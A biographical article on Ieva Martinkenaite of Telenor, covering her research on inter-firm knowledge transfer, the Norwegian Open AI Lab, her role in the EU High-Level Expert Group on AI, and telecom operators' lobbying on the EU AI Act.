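# Ieva Martinkenaite: career at Telenor and roles in European AI policy

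## Who is Ieva Martinkenaite, and how did she come to lead research at Telenor?

Ieva Martinkenaite is a management scholar who heads the AI work of Telenor, a Norwegian telecom group. Outside the company she is known mainly for her work on European AI policy. She sat on the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI from 2018 to 2020, and since 2019 she has chaired a task force on AI for Europe's telecom operators. She came to AI from business research, where she studied how companies learn from one another.

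Telenor is the dominant operator in Norway, and the Norwegian state owns more than half of it, according to Morningstar's *Telenor ASA*. Its shares trade in Oslo. Telenor reports over 114 million customers in the Nordic countries and Asia in 2026, and revenue of around NOK 77 billion in 2025. The group was larger in 2018, when Martinkenaite spoke of 178 million mobile customers in 12 markets, with nine in ten of those customers in Asia, in the International Institute of Communications' *Q&A with Ieva Martinkenaite*. Telenor has since sold its Pakistani company and its holding in True Corporation, a Thai operator.

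### Education and early posts

Martinkenaite has a master's degree in European public administration from K.U. Leuven in Belgium and a doctorate from BI Norwegian Business School in Oslo, according to the notice Telenor (2018) published when she joined the Commission's expert group. Telenor listed the field of her doctorate as business and economics in that notice, but as strategic management in later announcements, which is closer to what she published.

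Her early posts are harder to date. A speaker biography from the International Institute of Communications, *Ieva Martinkenaite (Dr)*, lists them without years: vice-dean at ISM University of Management and Economics in Lithuania, research fellow at BI and at the Fox School of Business in the United States, then senior research scientist and adviser at Telenor. Telenor credited her with "more than 15 years" of experience in both 2018 and 2022, so that figure doesn't show when her career began. She was at BI by 2009, because the manuscript of her first review is marked "Oslo, 2009" and gives a BI email address. Her articles of 2011 and 2012 list BI as her only affiliation, which suggests that she moved to Telenor after writing them.

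### Research on how companies learn

Her papers circle one problem: a company can have another company's knowledge within reach and still fail to use it.

In *Antecedents and consequences of inter-organizational knowledge transfer* (2011), Martinkenaite reviewed earlier studies to find out what helps or hinders knowledge transfer between allied firms, and whether it improves their performance. Her framework begins with the conditions for transfer, such as how hard the knowledge is to write down, how willing the partners are to teach and learn, and how much they trust each other. These conditions affect what the receiving firm learns, which in turn affects its profits, market share or new products. She concluded that access to a partner's knowledge does little for a firm's results until the firm has absorbed that knowledge and put it to use. However, few researchers had measured what firms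 learned, so much of the framework remained untested, which she acknowledged as a weakness.

Tacit knowledge, the kind held in people's skills and habits and hard to write down, is difficult for rivals to copy but also difficult for partners to learn. In her review, Martinkenaite cites the same 2002 study, by McEvily and Chakravarthy, for both the view that this lowers allied firms' long-term profits and the view that it gives firms a lasting advantage. She also calls for more research in transition economies, the countries moving from central planning to markets. She suggests that local firms there might become both more able and less willing to learn from foreign partners.

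She next studied companies that buy other companies. The management scholar Gabriel Szulanski had found in 1996 that knowledge spreads less easily within a firm when people cannot say exactly which actions produce a good result, when the recipients lack the capacity to absorb what they are given, and when relations between the two sides are strained. In *Antecedents of knowledge transfer in acquisitions* (2012), Martinkenaite asked whether the same three barriers matter after a takeover. Again using published studies, with their cases as illustrations, she concluded that they do, and that poor relations seem to matter even more than they do within one firm. For instance, a study of 430 top executives in 97 acquired American companies had linked a loss of standing after the takeover to a greater readiness to leave.

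At the end of the 2012 paper, she advised managers at acquiring firms to integrate slowly, rely on face-to-face contact to share tacit knowledge, and retain key staff, though she doubted that money alone would keep them. She acknowledged that the evidence on face-to-face contact was mixed. Visits and meetings had helped Swedish multinationals share technical know-how with the firms they bought, but personal contact had not helped in European takeovers of Silicon Valley firms.

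Absorptive capacity, a concept that goes back to Wesley Cohen and Daniel Levinthal, is a firm's ability to recognise, take in and use outside knowledge. In *The emergence of absorptive capacity through micro-macro level interactions*, Martinkenaite and Breunig (2015) asked how an organisation develops this ability when it is individuals who learn. The paper, which the *Journal of Business Research* printed in 2016, is also theoretical. Martinkenaite and Breunig returned to Cohen and Levinthal's original work and argued that later researchers had written at length about a firm's dealings with its surroundings but had neglected those between the firm and its own people. They described recognising the value of knowledge, assimilating it and applying it as three successive learning processes, and argued that the firm's capability grows out of the interaction between individual and organisational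 conditions in these processes.

### The AI lab in Trondheim

Her public record on AI begins with a Telenor laboratory. In August 2016, the company announced that it would set up a lab for AI and big data at the Norwegian University of Science and Technology (NTNU) in Trondheim, with the university and the research institute SINTEF as partners. In the press release, carried by EuropaWire (2016), Telenor also promised an Internet of Things (IoT) network, which would carry data from sensors and everyday objects. Norwegian startups and students would use it for free. Telenor expected the two projects to cost more than NOK 50 million over five years. Bjørn Taale Sandberg, then head of Telenor Research, justified the spending by citing the risk that a few large companies would dominate the technology.

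By March 2018 Martinkenaite was a vice president of Telenor Research and ran both the Telenor-NTNU AI-Lab and Start IoT. Start IoT was a programme to encourage research and new companies in IoT, and it seems to have grown out of the free network. She told the International Institute of Communications that the lab was open to companies and public bodies of any size, provided they brought real problems, datasets and people to work on them. The lab was to focus on machine learning, particularly deep learning, and had chosen health, the ocean, energy, smart environments and telecom as its areas of application.

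Sources disagree by a year on when the lab began. Martinkenaite gave 2016 in that interview, while Telenor and NTNU later counted from 2017. According to a notice from the time, *Opening of Telenor-NTNU AI-Lab and its first Hackathon* (Bye, 2017), the partners established the lab in 2016 and it began formal operation on 1 January 2017, which accounts for the difference. Ministers and executives attended the official opening on 8 March 2017.

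The founders brought four more companies into the lab in August 2018. The bank DNB, the energy company Equinor, the technology group Kongsberg and DNV GL, which certifies ships and industrial plant, agreed to contribute money, expertise and data, according to EuropaWire's *Telenor, NTNU, SINTEF, DNB, DNV GL, Equinor, Kongsberg Group to establish powerhouse* (2018). The lab then became the Norwegian Open AI Lab, which has no connection with the American company OpenAI.

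The lab's results are difficult to judge because the accounts come from its partners. Telenor's *Top 10 signs that Norway's Open AI Lab has lived up to expectations* reports 12 partners, 12 professors and more than 75 doctoral students at the end of 2020. More than 20 master's students had written theses with help from Telenor Research, on subjects such as cyber threats and air quality. These figures measure size and activity, and the list includes no product or saving that came out of the work. At the fifth anniversary in September 2022, the partners spoke of immediate results in their products and services, but NHH's *Norwegian Open AI LAB 5th anniversary* (2022) gives no examples.

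Martinkenaite has also sat on the lab's board. TM Forum's *Ieva Martinkenaite*, a speaker page for a June 2026 conference, still lists this role. The page gives her newer title, head of AI, but the text directly below it describes her as leader of the research unit. That text is evidently old, so it is poor evidence that she is on the board today.

### From the AI team to head of research

Her titles at Telenor changed several times in these years. In 2020 she was vice president of AI and IoT business development, according to Telenor's *AI innovation set to accelerate due to new research powerhouse*. By December 2021 she was head of analytics and AI, with a team of data scientists and machine-learning engineers, according to NorwAI's *Innovation board*. NorwAI is a research centre at NTNU that started in 2020 with NOK 260 million from the Research Council of Norway and industry partners,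 including Telenor. Martinkenaite chaired its innovation board, a small group that planned to meet the centre's directors twice a year and advise them on turning research into products.

She also sat on the board of Telenor Denmark, the group's Danish subsidiary, a seat she still held when Telenor announced her next promotion.

Sandberg left Telenor's top research post on 1 April 2022 to become chief strategy officer of DNA, Telenor's Finnish subsidiary, and Dagfinn Myhre stood in for him (Telenor, *Bjørn Taale Sandberg named Chief Strategy Officer and member of the executive team*). Telenor's announcement that Martinkenaite would succeed Sandberg is undated, but other sources place her start in autumn 2022. Gjærde (2022), in *New Chair of DIG*, still called Myhre head of Telenor Research on 29 August, and NTNU's *Norwegian Open AI Lab 5th anniversary* (2022) described Martinkenaite as Telenor's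 new head of research and innovation near the end of the year. The French financial site Zonebourse gives her first day as 2 November 2022, which fits these dates, but it is the only source for the exact day, and its profile of her contains a careless error, calling her "he".

Telenor renamed its research unit Telenor Research and Innovation when Martinkenaite took over. The company has funded its own research for more than 50 years, and the unit advises top management on new technology, customers and regulation. Sigve Brekke, then chief executive, said the new name was meant to stress the unit's role in innovation. He wanted its researchers to support growth and efficiency in Telenor's companies.

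### Why companies were slow to use AI

Soon after taking the post, Martinkenaite gave an interview about the lab's first five years. When asked whether society was using the full potential of AI, she answered "a big no". In Telenor's *Slow AI adoption* she argued that the technology already existed but that leaders and businesses did not understand what it could do. She said companies would have to change their culture before they could experiment with AI, and that this change was hard because it involved old habits and people's ability to change. She recommended that companies build new skills and share knowledge in places like the Norwegian Open AI Lab.

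Martinkenaite gave the lab itself as her example from Telenor. The company was running large projects there on automatic speech recognition and on detecting abnormal traffic in the radio access network, which connects phones to the mobile operator by radio. At the anniversary, Telenor scientist Sara Malacarne showed visitors how her group had used AI to find faults in that network. Martinkenaite said none of this would have been possible if Telenor had not put its time, people, data and problems into the lab. The interview has no figures on how widely companies used AI or on what the projects had saved or improved. It is also an article in which one of the lab's funders recommends the lab, so it is better evidence of her opinion than of the state of Norwegian business.

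The argument partly resembles her academic work. Leaders who cannot see what AI is good for are failing at the step she and Breunig put first, recognising the value of outside knowledge. A lab where company staff work alongside researchers also provides the kind of close contact she had recommended for sharing knowledge that people cannot write down. But she did not mention her papers in the interview, and in one respect she had moved away from them. In 2022 she blamed the recipients for failures to learn, whereas in 2011 and 2012 she had complained that researchers explained such failures by what the recipient already knew and paid too little attention to how ambiguous the knowledge itself can be.

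A year later she added age to the explanation. At a conference held by NHH, the Norwegian School of Economics, she asked an audience of almost 80 business leaders, researchers and students which of them were on TikTok. She told Folkestad (2023, *We need even more young leaders*) that leaders might not understand the young people who would be their next customers. She wanted more young people in leading posts, more effort on recruiting and developing talent, and leaders who learn from the people they hire. Bram Timmermans, the professor who directed the research centre behind the conference, disagreed about the cause: "It's not about age, but about attitude." But he partly supported her earlier complaint, saying that several studies suggested senior managers in Norway lacked digital know-how and felt less urgency about AI than their middle managers and staff did.

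## What did she do in the European Commission's expert group on AI?

In April 2018 the European Commission, the EU's executive, published an AI strategy to raise investment, prepare for changes to work and society, and settle an ethical and legal framework. That June it set up the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence to help carry out the strategy. Nathalie Smuha, who coordinated the group for the Commission, gives a more practical reason for the work on ethics in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (Smuha, 2019). She writes that governments and organisations were drafting so many sets of AI principles that companies in the EU were unsure which to follow. The Commission wanted one European set, detailed enough for people who build and use AI systems to act on. It also asked the group for recommendations on policy and investment.

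### Who got a seat

In March 2018, the European Commission's *Call for Applications for the Selection of Members* limited the group to 30 members, but in June the Commission appointed 52 from nearly 500 applicants, according to its *Commission appoints expert group on AI and launches the European AI Alliance* (2018). Applicants had to show experience in AI or a related field such as law, ethics or consumer protection. When an organisation applied, the Commission also considered the seniority of its proposed representative. Members served for two years without pay.

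Industry was the largest bloc in the group. Klöver and Fanta, in *No red lines*, counted 23 members from companies, or 26 with trade associations, which was half the group, and only four experts in ethics. According to Breton (2022), in *Answer given by Mr Breton on behalf of the European Commission*, the group had shrunk to 50 members by the end: 23 from industry, 17 from universities, six from civil society and four from public bodies. Access Now, a digital rights organisation that had a member in the group, complains in *Laying down the law on AI* of "a majority of business representatives", but neither count shows a majority.

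Telenor and the French company Orange were the only telecom operators in the expert group. Norway is outside the EU, which may explain why Martinkenaite said in Telenor's announcement that her appointment "puts Telenor and Norway on the AI map in Europe".

### Expert or company representative?

The call for applications offered three kinds of membership. People who joined in a personal capacity had to act independently and in the public interest, and declare their interests to the Commission. Others represented an interest that many organisations shared. Companies, universities and campaign groups could also join and name a representative, who did not have to file a declaration.

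Martinkenaite was very probably Telenor's representative in the group. When the group published its guidelines, Telenor described itself as one of two operators representing the telecom industry there, and she said she was pleased that the Commission had "invited us to join this process". ETNO, the association of Europe's large telecom operators, credited "Telenor and Orange" with the work and did not name either company's delegate as a member. Telenor's first announcement said that the Commission had appointed Martinkenaite herself as one of 52 experts, but this is weak evidence that she did not represent the company. The Commission's register of expert groups should settle the question, but the copy of its entry in EU Monitor's *High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence* (2018) lists no members.

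As Telenor's representative, she would have had no duty to set the company's interests aside. Her public statements from these years should therefore be read as the company's position as well as her own.

### The views she brought

She set out her views twice while the Commission was taking applications. In a March 2018 interview with the International Institute of Communications, she said that a European AI strategy should, "in Telenor's opinion", have four pillars: better access to data, critical skills, strong innovation ecosystems and ethical principles that make AI easier to use. She argued that advanced machine learning needs huge amounts of data, and that companies and countries elsewhere were already exploiting theirs. She said Europe needed ways to share data across borders, which made privacy an important area of regulation. She also wanted Norway to "move fast" and experiment without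 building large bureaucracies.

She proposed "trusted AI by design" as Europe's place in the market. She meant that AI systems should be transparent, explainable and certified so that citizens could trust them. She didn't say who would certify them or what certification would require.

Within two weeks, Martinkenaite was giving ethics a higher priority. In *Ethical Standards in Artificial Intelligence*, Martinkenaite (2018) called ethical standards "perhaps most critical of all", after recent alarm over the misuse of personal data had shaken technology companies and financial markets. She argued, largely on commercial grounds, that people will not let companies share their data unless they trust them, and that European AI companies cannot grow without shared data. On this view, ethics and growth support each other. She did not discuss what should happen when they conflict, a question that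 later split the expert group.

### What the records show of her part

The group first met in Brussels on 27 June 2018. The European Commission's *Minutes of the 1st Meeting* (2018) list Martinkenaite among the 44 members present. The minutes report what members argued without naming the speakers. They also describe two working groups, one for ethics and one for policy and investment, but do not record which she joined.

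The European Commission's *Outcomes of the AI HLEG Workshop of 20 September 2018* (2018) attributes opinions only to "some experts" or "several experts", and nothing in it links any of them to Martinkenaite. Several of the points sound like hers, but many companies and officials held such views in 2018. Participants discussed a seal for trusted AI, better access to data, and trustworthiness as a competitive advantage for European companies, and they suggested call-centre agents as a test case for the guidelines. The group's draft was organised around the phrase "Trusted AI" until some members argued for "trustworthy", on the grounds that developers have to earn trust by showing good results.

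The anonymity of individual contributions was partly deliberate. Under the European Commission's *Rules of Procedure of the High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence*, deliberations were confidential and the whole group adopted each document, by consensus where possible. Membership also does not prove that she agreed with every line. According to the European Commission's *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), the group issued its first draft of the guidelines "without prejudice to the individual position of its members". The records establish that she took part, but the results should be credited to the group as a whole.

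### The ethics guidelines

The group published that draft in December 2018, received more than 500 comments, and released the final *Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* on 8 April 2019. The group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical, and robust. It included both technical and social robustness because a system can do harm even when its makers mean well.

The guidelines go from the abstract to the practical. They start with four principles, which the group drew from fundamental rights: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability, meaning that people can understand how a system works and what it is for. From these the group derived seven requirements, and it turned each requirement into questions that a company can ask about its own system. Smuha lists what the requirements cover:

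| Requirement | What it covers |
|---|---|
| Human agency and oversight | Fundamental rights, human agency, human oversight |
| Technical robustness and safety | Resistance to attack, fallback plans, accuracy, reliability |
| Privacy and data governance | Privacy, quality of data, access to data |
| Transparency | Traceability, explainability, communication |
| Diversity, non-discrimination and fairness | Avoiding unfair bias, accessibility, involving those affected |
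| Societal and environmental wellbeing | Sustainability, social impact, democracy |
| Accountability | Auditing, reporting of harm, trade-offs, redress |

Suppose a telecom operator uses AI to decide which customers may pay for a phone in instalments, and the system rejects someone. Transparency could then require traceability, explainability and communication. For traceability, the operator would need to record the data and model version behind the refusal so that its staff could reconstruct the decision. For explainability, it would need to tell the customer what had counted against them, such as two unpaid bills, in terms they could check and dispute. For communication, it would need to tell customers that an AI system was involved and how reliable it was.

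Explainability is the hardest of the three. Klöver and Fanta point out that making a system easier to explain may reduce its accuracy. The guidelines call for an explanation when a system has a decisive effect on someone's life, but researchers were still looking for good ways to produce one. The guidelines are also voluntary, so the operator in the example could ignore all of this without penalty unless an existing law required it.

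Martinkenaite cautiously welcomed the guidelines. In Telenor's statement, she called AI ethics "a complex topic with unsolved challenges" and described the guidelines as a starting point for discussion in Europe and beyond. Outside her quoted remarks, Telenor went further, saying that it "fully supports" the guidelines. It presented them as a way to encourage self-regulation and as a start towards a "rights-based, self-regulating innovation ecosystem".

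Others shared Telenor's preference for self-regulation. At the September workshop, the prevailing opinion in the sessions on transparency and accountability was that AI did not need its own law, because general law should be able to cover it. Access Now, by contrast, valued the guidelines because the group had based its principles on the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, which should make them easier to turn into binding law.

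### Recommendations and a checklist

The group's second main document, published on 26 June 2019, made 33 recommendations to EU institutions and national governments. They included a single European market for trustworthy AI and 720 university chairs in AI ethics. The group favoured rules in proportion to risk and a review of existing law to find gaps, according to ETNO's *Trustworthy AI* (2019). ETNO, whose members sell fast networks and 5G, welcomed the group's emphasis on both.

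Martinkenaite responded in Telenor's statement that "Building European leadership in AI requires massive investment and a strong focus on innovation," and she again described trustworthy AI as a possible competitive advantage. ETNO published nearly the same words from her as chair of its AI task force, but its version called only for endorsing the recommendations, while Telenor's wanted Europe to start "endorsing and implementing" them. Because she made nearly the same statement for both organisations, it is hard to separate her own opinion from theirs. Telenor also said that its seat in the group meant it could bring lessons from Brussels to Norway's national AI strategy and to discussions in its Asian markets.

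She covered the same themes in a talk at NTNU, *How to ensure AI uptake and acceleration in business*. The undated slides list her as a member of the expert group. They consist mostly of headings, which closely match her four pillars of 2018: data sharing, talent, collaboration between researchers, industry and government, and "Trustworthy AI. The Enabler." One heading, "Talents first. Investments second", puts skills ahead of the investment she stressed in June 2019, but the slides don't explain why.

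In July 2020 the group finished its work with a new version of the assessment list, written as a checklist for businesses, and three papers, which covered healthcare, manufacturing and the public sector but not telecoms. DIGITALEUROPE (2020), a technology lobby whose director sat in the group, reported that the group had found Europeans well protected from harm and had named a lack of skills, data and infrastructure as the main obstacles to AI in the three sectors.

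### The dispute over red lines

Thomas Metzinger, a German philosopher and the best-known critic of the guidelines, helped to write them as a member of the group. He and Urs Bergmann of the online retailer Zalando were responsible for defining "red lines", uses of AI that Europe should never allow. They held workshops and proposed several, including research on autonomous weapons, scoring of citizens, automatic identification of people by their faces, and AI systems that hide that they are AI. Metzinger told Klöver and Fanta that industry members then pressed the group to delete the term "red lines" from the whole document.

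He later gave more detail in EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022). He said the group's chair, Pekka Ala-Pietilä, a former Nokia executive, had told him to remove every mention of "non-negotiable" uses, and that industry representatives had threatened to leave if the word stayed. Ursula Pachl, who represented the European consumer organisation BEUC, said that Cecilia Bonefeld-Dahl, the head of the industry group DIGITALEUROPE, had made sure the term "red lines" disappeared.

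Metzinger called the result "ethics washing", meaning that companies keep an ethics debate going to delay or prevent binding law. He also rejected the group's central term, "trustworthy AI", arguing that only people can be trustworthy and that a dishonest company with reliable AI will do harm more effectively. Yet he considered the guidelines "the best in the world on the subject", in an article excerpted in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Expert commentary*. In *The European Commission's Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI*, Haggstrom (2019) shared his disappointment, but he was hardly a neutral observer because he had worked with Metzinger on passages that the group left out.

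The group also cut a section on long-term risks, such as AI systems that escape human control, but the strongest resistance to it came from two academics rather than from industry. According to Klöver and Fanta, Virginia Dignum and Luciano Floridi threatened to withdraw if the section stayed. The group dropped the term "red lines", but the final guidelines still discuss hidden AI systems, the tracking of individuals and autonomous weapons as "critical concerns" rather than prohibitions.

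The replies to Metzinger mostly defend the group's membership. Bonefeld-Dahl called it "a very diverse multi-stakeholder group", and Breton, then the responsible EU commissioner, argued that its work went well beyond ethics and required companies of different sizes from different sectors. Floridi and Andrea Renda, another academic member, responded to a separate charge that technology companies had funded their institutions or posts. They said the money had not influenced them. These are reasonable points about the group's members, but none of them disputes Metzinger's account of how the red lines were removed. Neither Metzinger nor Pachl mentions Martinkenaite or Telenor in these articles, and her position on the red lines is unknown.

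### From guidelines to law

The Commission did go on to legislate, though Metzinger had feared that ethics would replace law. It began with a policy paper in February 2020, on which the group seemed to have little influence. In Tagesspiegel Background's *Europe needs more guts when it comes to AI ethics*, Metzinger and Mark Coeckelbergh, another philosopher in the group, complained that the Commission had written the paper without the group's direct input and that members had to read about it in the press.

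The guidelines had a clearer influence on the AI Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. EUobserver reports that the proposal used five of the seven requirements. The Commission considered environmental and social wellbeing "too vague for a legal act", but the group had counted these as one requirement, so EUobserver's account leaves the second omission unclear. The preamble to the final Act of 2024 recalls all seven as non-binding principles. The Act also bans certain uses of AI, including some forms of social scoring, one of Metzinger's red lines.

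## How has she represented telecom operators and advised governments on AI?

While the Commission was turning the expert group's guidelines into law, Martinkenaite chaired the group in which Europe's telecom operators agreed on what they wanted from that law. Two associations lobby for the operators in Brussels, ETNO (now Connect Europe) and GSMA Europe, the European branch of the global mobile operators' association.

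### The operators' task force

The AI task force identifies technology trends and the industry's interests in AI, and gives regular input on policy, according to Connect Europe's *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*. It works on AI regulation and product liability, the rules on who pays when a product does harm. Connect Europe names Martinkenaite as chair but doesn't say when she started. She was chair by June 2019, when ETNO quoted her in that role.

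Sources differ on whose task force it is. Connect Europe presents it as its own, as did ETNO's older page, *Artificial Intelligence Task Force*, and neither page mentions the GSMA. But NorwAI described it in 2021 as a joint task force of ETNO and GSMA Europe, and TM Forum describes her as leading a working group for both. Most likely, the task force belongs to ETNO and prepares positions with GSMA Europe. ETNO responded to the Commission alone in 2020, but the two associations published a joint paper on the AI Act the next year, with a policy contact at each. Neither NorwAI nor TM Forum lists any other GSMA post for her.

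The task force drafts the industry's requests to the EU institutions. The Commission drafts EU laws, and the European Parliament and the Council, which represents national governments, amend and adopt them. The technology news site ZDNet therefore overstated the task force's role when it wrote that the group "drafts AI regulation for the industry in Europe". ZDNet's article survives as a repost, Hi-Network's *Every country must decide own definition of acceptable AI use* (2021), and a follow-up column, Hi-Network's *Singapore must take caution with AI use, review approach to public trust*, repeats the claim. The papers don't carry Martinkenaite's name, so their wording is evidence of what the associations wanted, not of her personal opinions.

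### The reply to the White Paper

In its White Paper of February 2020, the Commission proposed strict rules for AI when both the sector, such as healthcare, and the particular use were high-risk. The operators replied that June in ETNO's *European Commission's White Paper on Artificial Intelligence* (2020). ETNO supported both conditions and accepted compulsory checks before a high-risk system goes on sale. It complained mainly that the Commission had written too much about rules and too little about investment. ETNO noted that the White Paper did not mention public procurement, although public spending makes up nearly half of the EU's GDP.

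ETNO also wanted a narrower definition of AI. The Commission had described AI as technologies that combine data, algorithms and computing power, which could cover almost any software. ETNO preferred the definition in the expert group's guidelines.

The operators worried about customers in high-risk sectors. If an operator used AI to maintain the quality of a hospital's connection, the network software might need the same checks as a diagnostic tool, because healthcare is a high-risk sector. ETNO asked the Commission to count only harm that an AI system causes directly. Otherwise, it argued, the same component would be high-risk in one place and not in another, and its developer might not know in advance where it would be used. That is a fair point about developers, but a patient can also come to harm because a connection fails, and ETNO's test would leave that risk to other laws.

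ETNO opposed special liability rules for AI and wanted the makers of hardware and software to bear more of the responsibility. This would help operators that build services on other companies' technology. The Commission proposed a separate AI liability law in 2022 but withdrew the proposal in 2025.

ETNO was stricter about biometric identification, which includes facial recognition. It called its use in public spaces "highly problematic" and said that, if lawmakers permitted it at all, they should always treat it as high-risk and add further limits. The final Act is close to this position, as it bans most live use by police in public places and lists remote biometric identification as high-risk.

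### The joint paper on the AI Act

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, it dropped the sector test and instead listed specific high-risk uses, such as sorting job applications. The *ETNO-GSMA position paper on European Commission proposal for an Artificial Intelligence Act* welcomed the change because it gave companies more legal certainty. ETNO had praised the sector test for the same reason a year earlier.

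The associations still found the list too crude. They argued that a recruitment chatbot that only gives applicants information is less dangerous than one that decides whom to hire, but that the proposal might treat both as high-risk. They wanted regulators to consider what a system decides, how transparent it is and which methods it uses, because they thought machine learning could pose a greater risk than predictive statistics. The first two tests make sense, but the third is weaker because a lender can deny someone a loan just as effectively with a simple statistical score as with a neural network.

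They also feared that heavy duties would discourage companies from using AI at all. The Act that Parliament and the Council adopted in 2024 met some of their requests:

| What the associations asked for | Their reason | What the 2024 Act did |
|---|---|---|
| A narrower definition of AI | The draft listed statistical methods that ordinary software also uses | Dropped the list of methods and defined AI by its ability to infer outputs from inputs |
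| Attention to context in judging risk | The same kind of system can be harmless or harmful | Exempted some systems on the high-risk list, such as those that do a narrow procedural task |
| Realistic standards for data | No one can guarantee data "free of errors" | Required this only "to the best extent possible" |
| Lighter record-keeping | Keeping technical documents for ten years is costly | Kept the ten-year rule |
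| Compulsory regulatory sandboxes, where companies test AI under supervision | The draft left countries free not to set them up | Required every country to have one |
| Protection against attacks that reveal training data | The draft covered attempts to manipulate a system but not to extract its data | Added "confidentiality attacks" to the threats that developers must address |
| Seats for business, researchers and consumers on the EU's AI board | The draft gave them none | Reserved the board for member states but created a separate advisory forum |

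These matches show that the associations accepted the Act's basic design and concentrated on its scope and cost. They even asked for a stricter rule about attacks on training data. It is unclear whether the operators caused the changes, because governments, other industries and campaign groups were seeking amendments at the same time.

### Delaying the high-risk rules

The Act came into force in August 2024, and its duties for the listed high-risk uses were due to start two years later. Companies were waiting for harmonised standards, the technical documents that turn a general duty such as accuracy into steps an engineer can follow. If a company follows them, the law presumes that it complies. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC missed their first deadline, in April 2025, and an extended one that August, according to the European Parliament's briefing *AI Act* (2025), last updated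 in October 2026.

In October 2025, Connect Europe and the GSMA (2025) asked the Commission to postpone the high-risk rules by one year. They argued that companies could not begin preparing internally until the standards were complete. The Commission was then preparing its Digital Omnibus, a plan to simplify several digital laws.

The associations also wanted a tighter definition of "safety component". The Act treats an AI system as high-risk if it protects people or critical infrastructure from physical harm, and digital networks can count as critical infrastructure. The operators feared that this would include software that only defends a network against hackers, and so discourage them from using it. The Act's preamble already excludes components meant solely for cybersecurity in critical infrastructure, but the associations wanted a clear definition in the law itself that would also cover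 radio equipment.

They made their boldest request on data, calling for the repeal of the ePrivacy Directive, an EU law with some duties that apply only to telecom operators, while keeping the confidentiality of communications in general law. They also wanted the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, to recognise AI training as a legitimate reason for using personal data, with safeguards such as a right to object. ETNO had complained in 2020 that privacy rules for telecoms seriously limited operators' use of personal data to train AI. The Commission dealt with data law in a separate proposal.

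When the Commission published its Omnibus proposal on AI, the two associations called it "a positive first step" (GSMA, 2025). They supported its changes to the duty to train staff in AI and to the registration of systems that are not high-risk, but wanted simpler deadlines and a quick decision.

The operators got the delay when Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus. The European Parliament dates the adoption to 29 May 2026, although one critic, Raposo, dates Parliament's vote to June. The rules for listed high-risk uses will now start on 2 December 2027, sixteen months later than planned, and those for AI inside regulated products on 2 August 2028. Countries have until August 2027 to open their sandboxes. The operators were right about the standards, since only one, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026. The Omnibus also made the Act stricter in one respect. Since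 2 December 2026, the Act has banned AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent.

The strongest case against the delay comes from the people the high-risk rules protect. The European Commission's *AI Act* lists software that sorts CVs and scores credit among the high-risk uses. Job applicants and borrowers must now wait sixteen more months for the Act's safeguards, though data protection and discrimination law still apply. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, also criticizes the Omnibus, but she thinks the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. She calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" because the EU has delayed the rules without fixing them.

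### What she told ZDNet

In the ZDNet interview of September 2021, Martinkenaite gave her own views on what Singapore could learn from Europe. She wanted regulators to be practical and to understand how laws affect business. She said ethical frameworks can look good on paper, but companies must be able to use them, and governments should keep revising them in response to feedback. She also reported worries in the EU about relying on a few American and Chinese companies for computing infrastructure and machine-learning tools, and urged governments to encourage investment in local alternatives.

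In the interview, she said that each country must decide for itself which uses of AI are acceptable, and that there were no right or wrong decisions. She gave facial recognition by police as an example. It could help to catch criminals and prevent accidents, she said, but there was evidence that it discriminated by race, class and gender. She therefore thought governments should consult their citizens, and called this "a dialogue every country needs to have."

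Her advice was for Singapore, and it fits poorly with EU law. The Act now prohibits nine practices in every member state, including emotion recognition at work, and the Commission had already proposed common bans when she spoke. Her advice is also hard to reconcile with the operators' own position, since ETNO had warned in 2020 against "divergent national requirements" that would hold back AI in the single market. Still, EU governments keep part of the choice she described. The Act's ban on live facial recognition by police has exceptions, for instance to find missing people, and each member state decides whether to allow them and can pass stricter rules of its own.

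Her remark that no decision is right or wrong is a harder problem. Michelle Bachelet, then the UN's human rights chief, had just called for a ban on AI that breaches international human rights law, which would leave governments no choice about some uses. Martinkenaite herself set a condition that does not seem to vary by country. She said no one should use facial recognition without human intervention, proper governance or quality checks until developers solve the errors linked to skin colour and facial features. Bachelet's office wanted a stricter rule, a moratorium on biometric technology in public spaces until authorities could show that it had no serious problems with accuracy or discrimination. Under Martinkenaite's condition, police could keep using a flawed system as long as people supervised it, so much would depend on how good the supervision was.

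### Norway's AI billion

ZDNet also reported that she gave input on the Norwegian government's position on proposed EU laws, but didn't say in what capacity. Her work for the Research Council of Norway is much better documented.

In September 2023 the Norwegian government promised at least NOK 1 billion over five years for research on AI and digital technology. The Research Council (Forskningsrådet) set up an expert committee to advise on how to spend it. *Frukostseminar om KI-satsinga med den rådgivande ekspertgruppa til Forskningsrådet* (Råd, 2023) lists Martinkenaite as one of the committee's 13 members, led by Tanja Storsul. The committee had until 15 November to describe the situation and set goals, and until 20 December to propose measures. The new money would raise the council's annual spending on AI from about NOK 700 million to 900 million.

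The first memo, Forskningsrådet's *1. notat fra rådgivende ekspertgruppe for KI-satsingen*, also lists her as a member. The government had asked for research on the effects of AI on society, the technology itself, and its use in innovation. The committee recommended treating these areas together, with trust, responsibility and creativity as common themes. It narrowed the programme from digital technology in general to AI and closely related fields, and left large computing facilities and most sector-specific projects to other budgets.

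The committee thought much of the AI in use was immature and opaque. It wanted research to make systems more accurate, easier to explain and more energy-efficient, and to measure how uncertain their results are. It also warned that the training data of large models contained little Norwegian material, and asked for research on how AI affects the Norwegian and Sami languages and cultures. Some of this resembles the expert group's requirements for trustworthy AI, but the memo does not show which member contributed what.

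In its second memo, the committee described a group of research centres as one of several options, according to the University of Bergen's *Utlysning av midler til KI-forskning*. The Research Council's board chose that option in February 2024 and set aside NOK 850 million for four to six centres. In the council's *Skal opprette forskningssentre for kunstig intelligens* (2024), board chair Gunnar Bovim praised the committee's advice to work across disciplines and national borders and said the board was building on it. The advice clearly had some influence, but the board also drew on other submissions, and the council had received more than 110 in writing.

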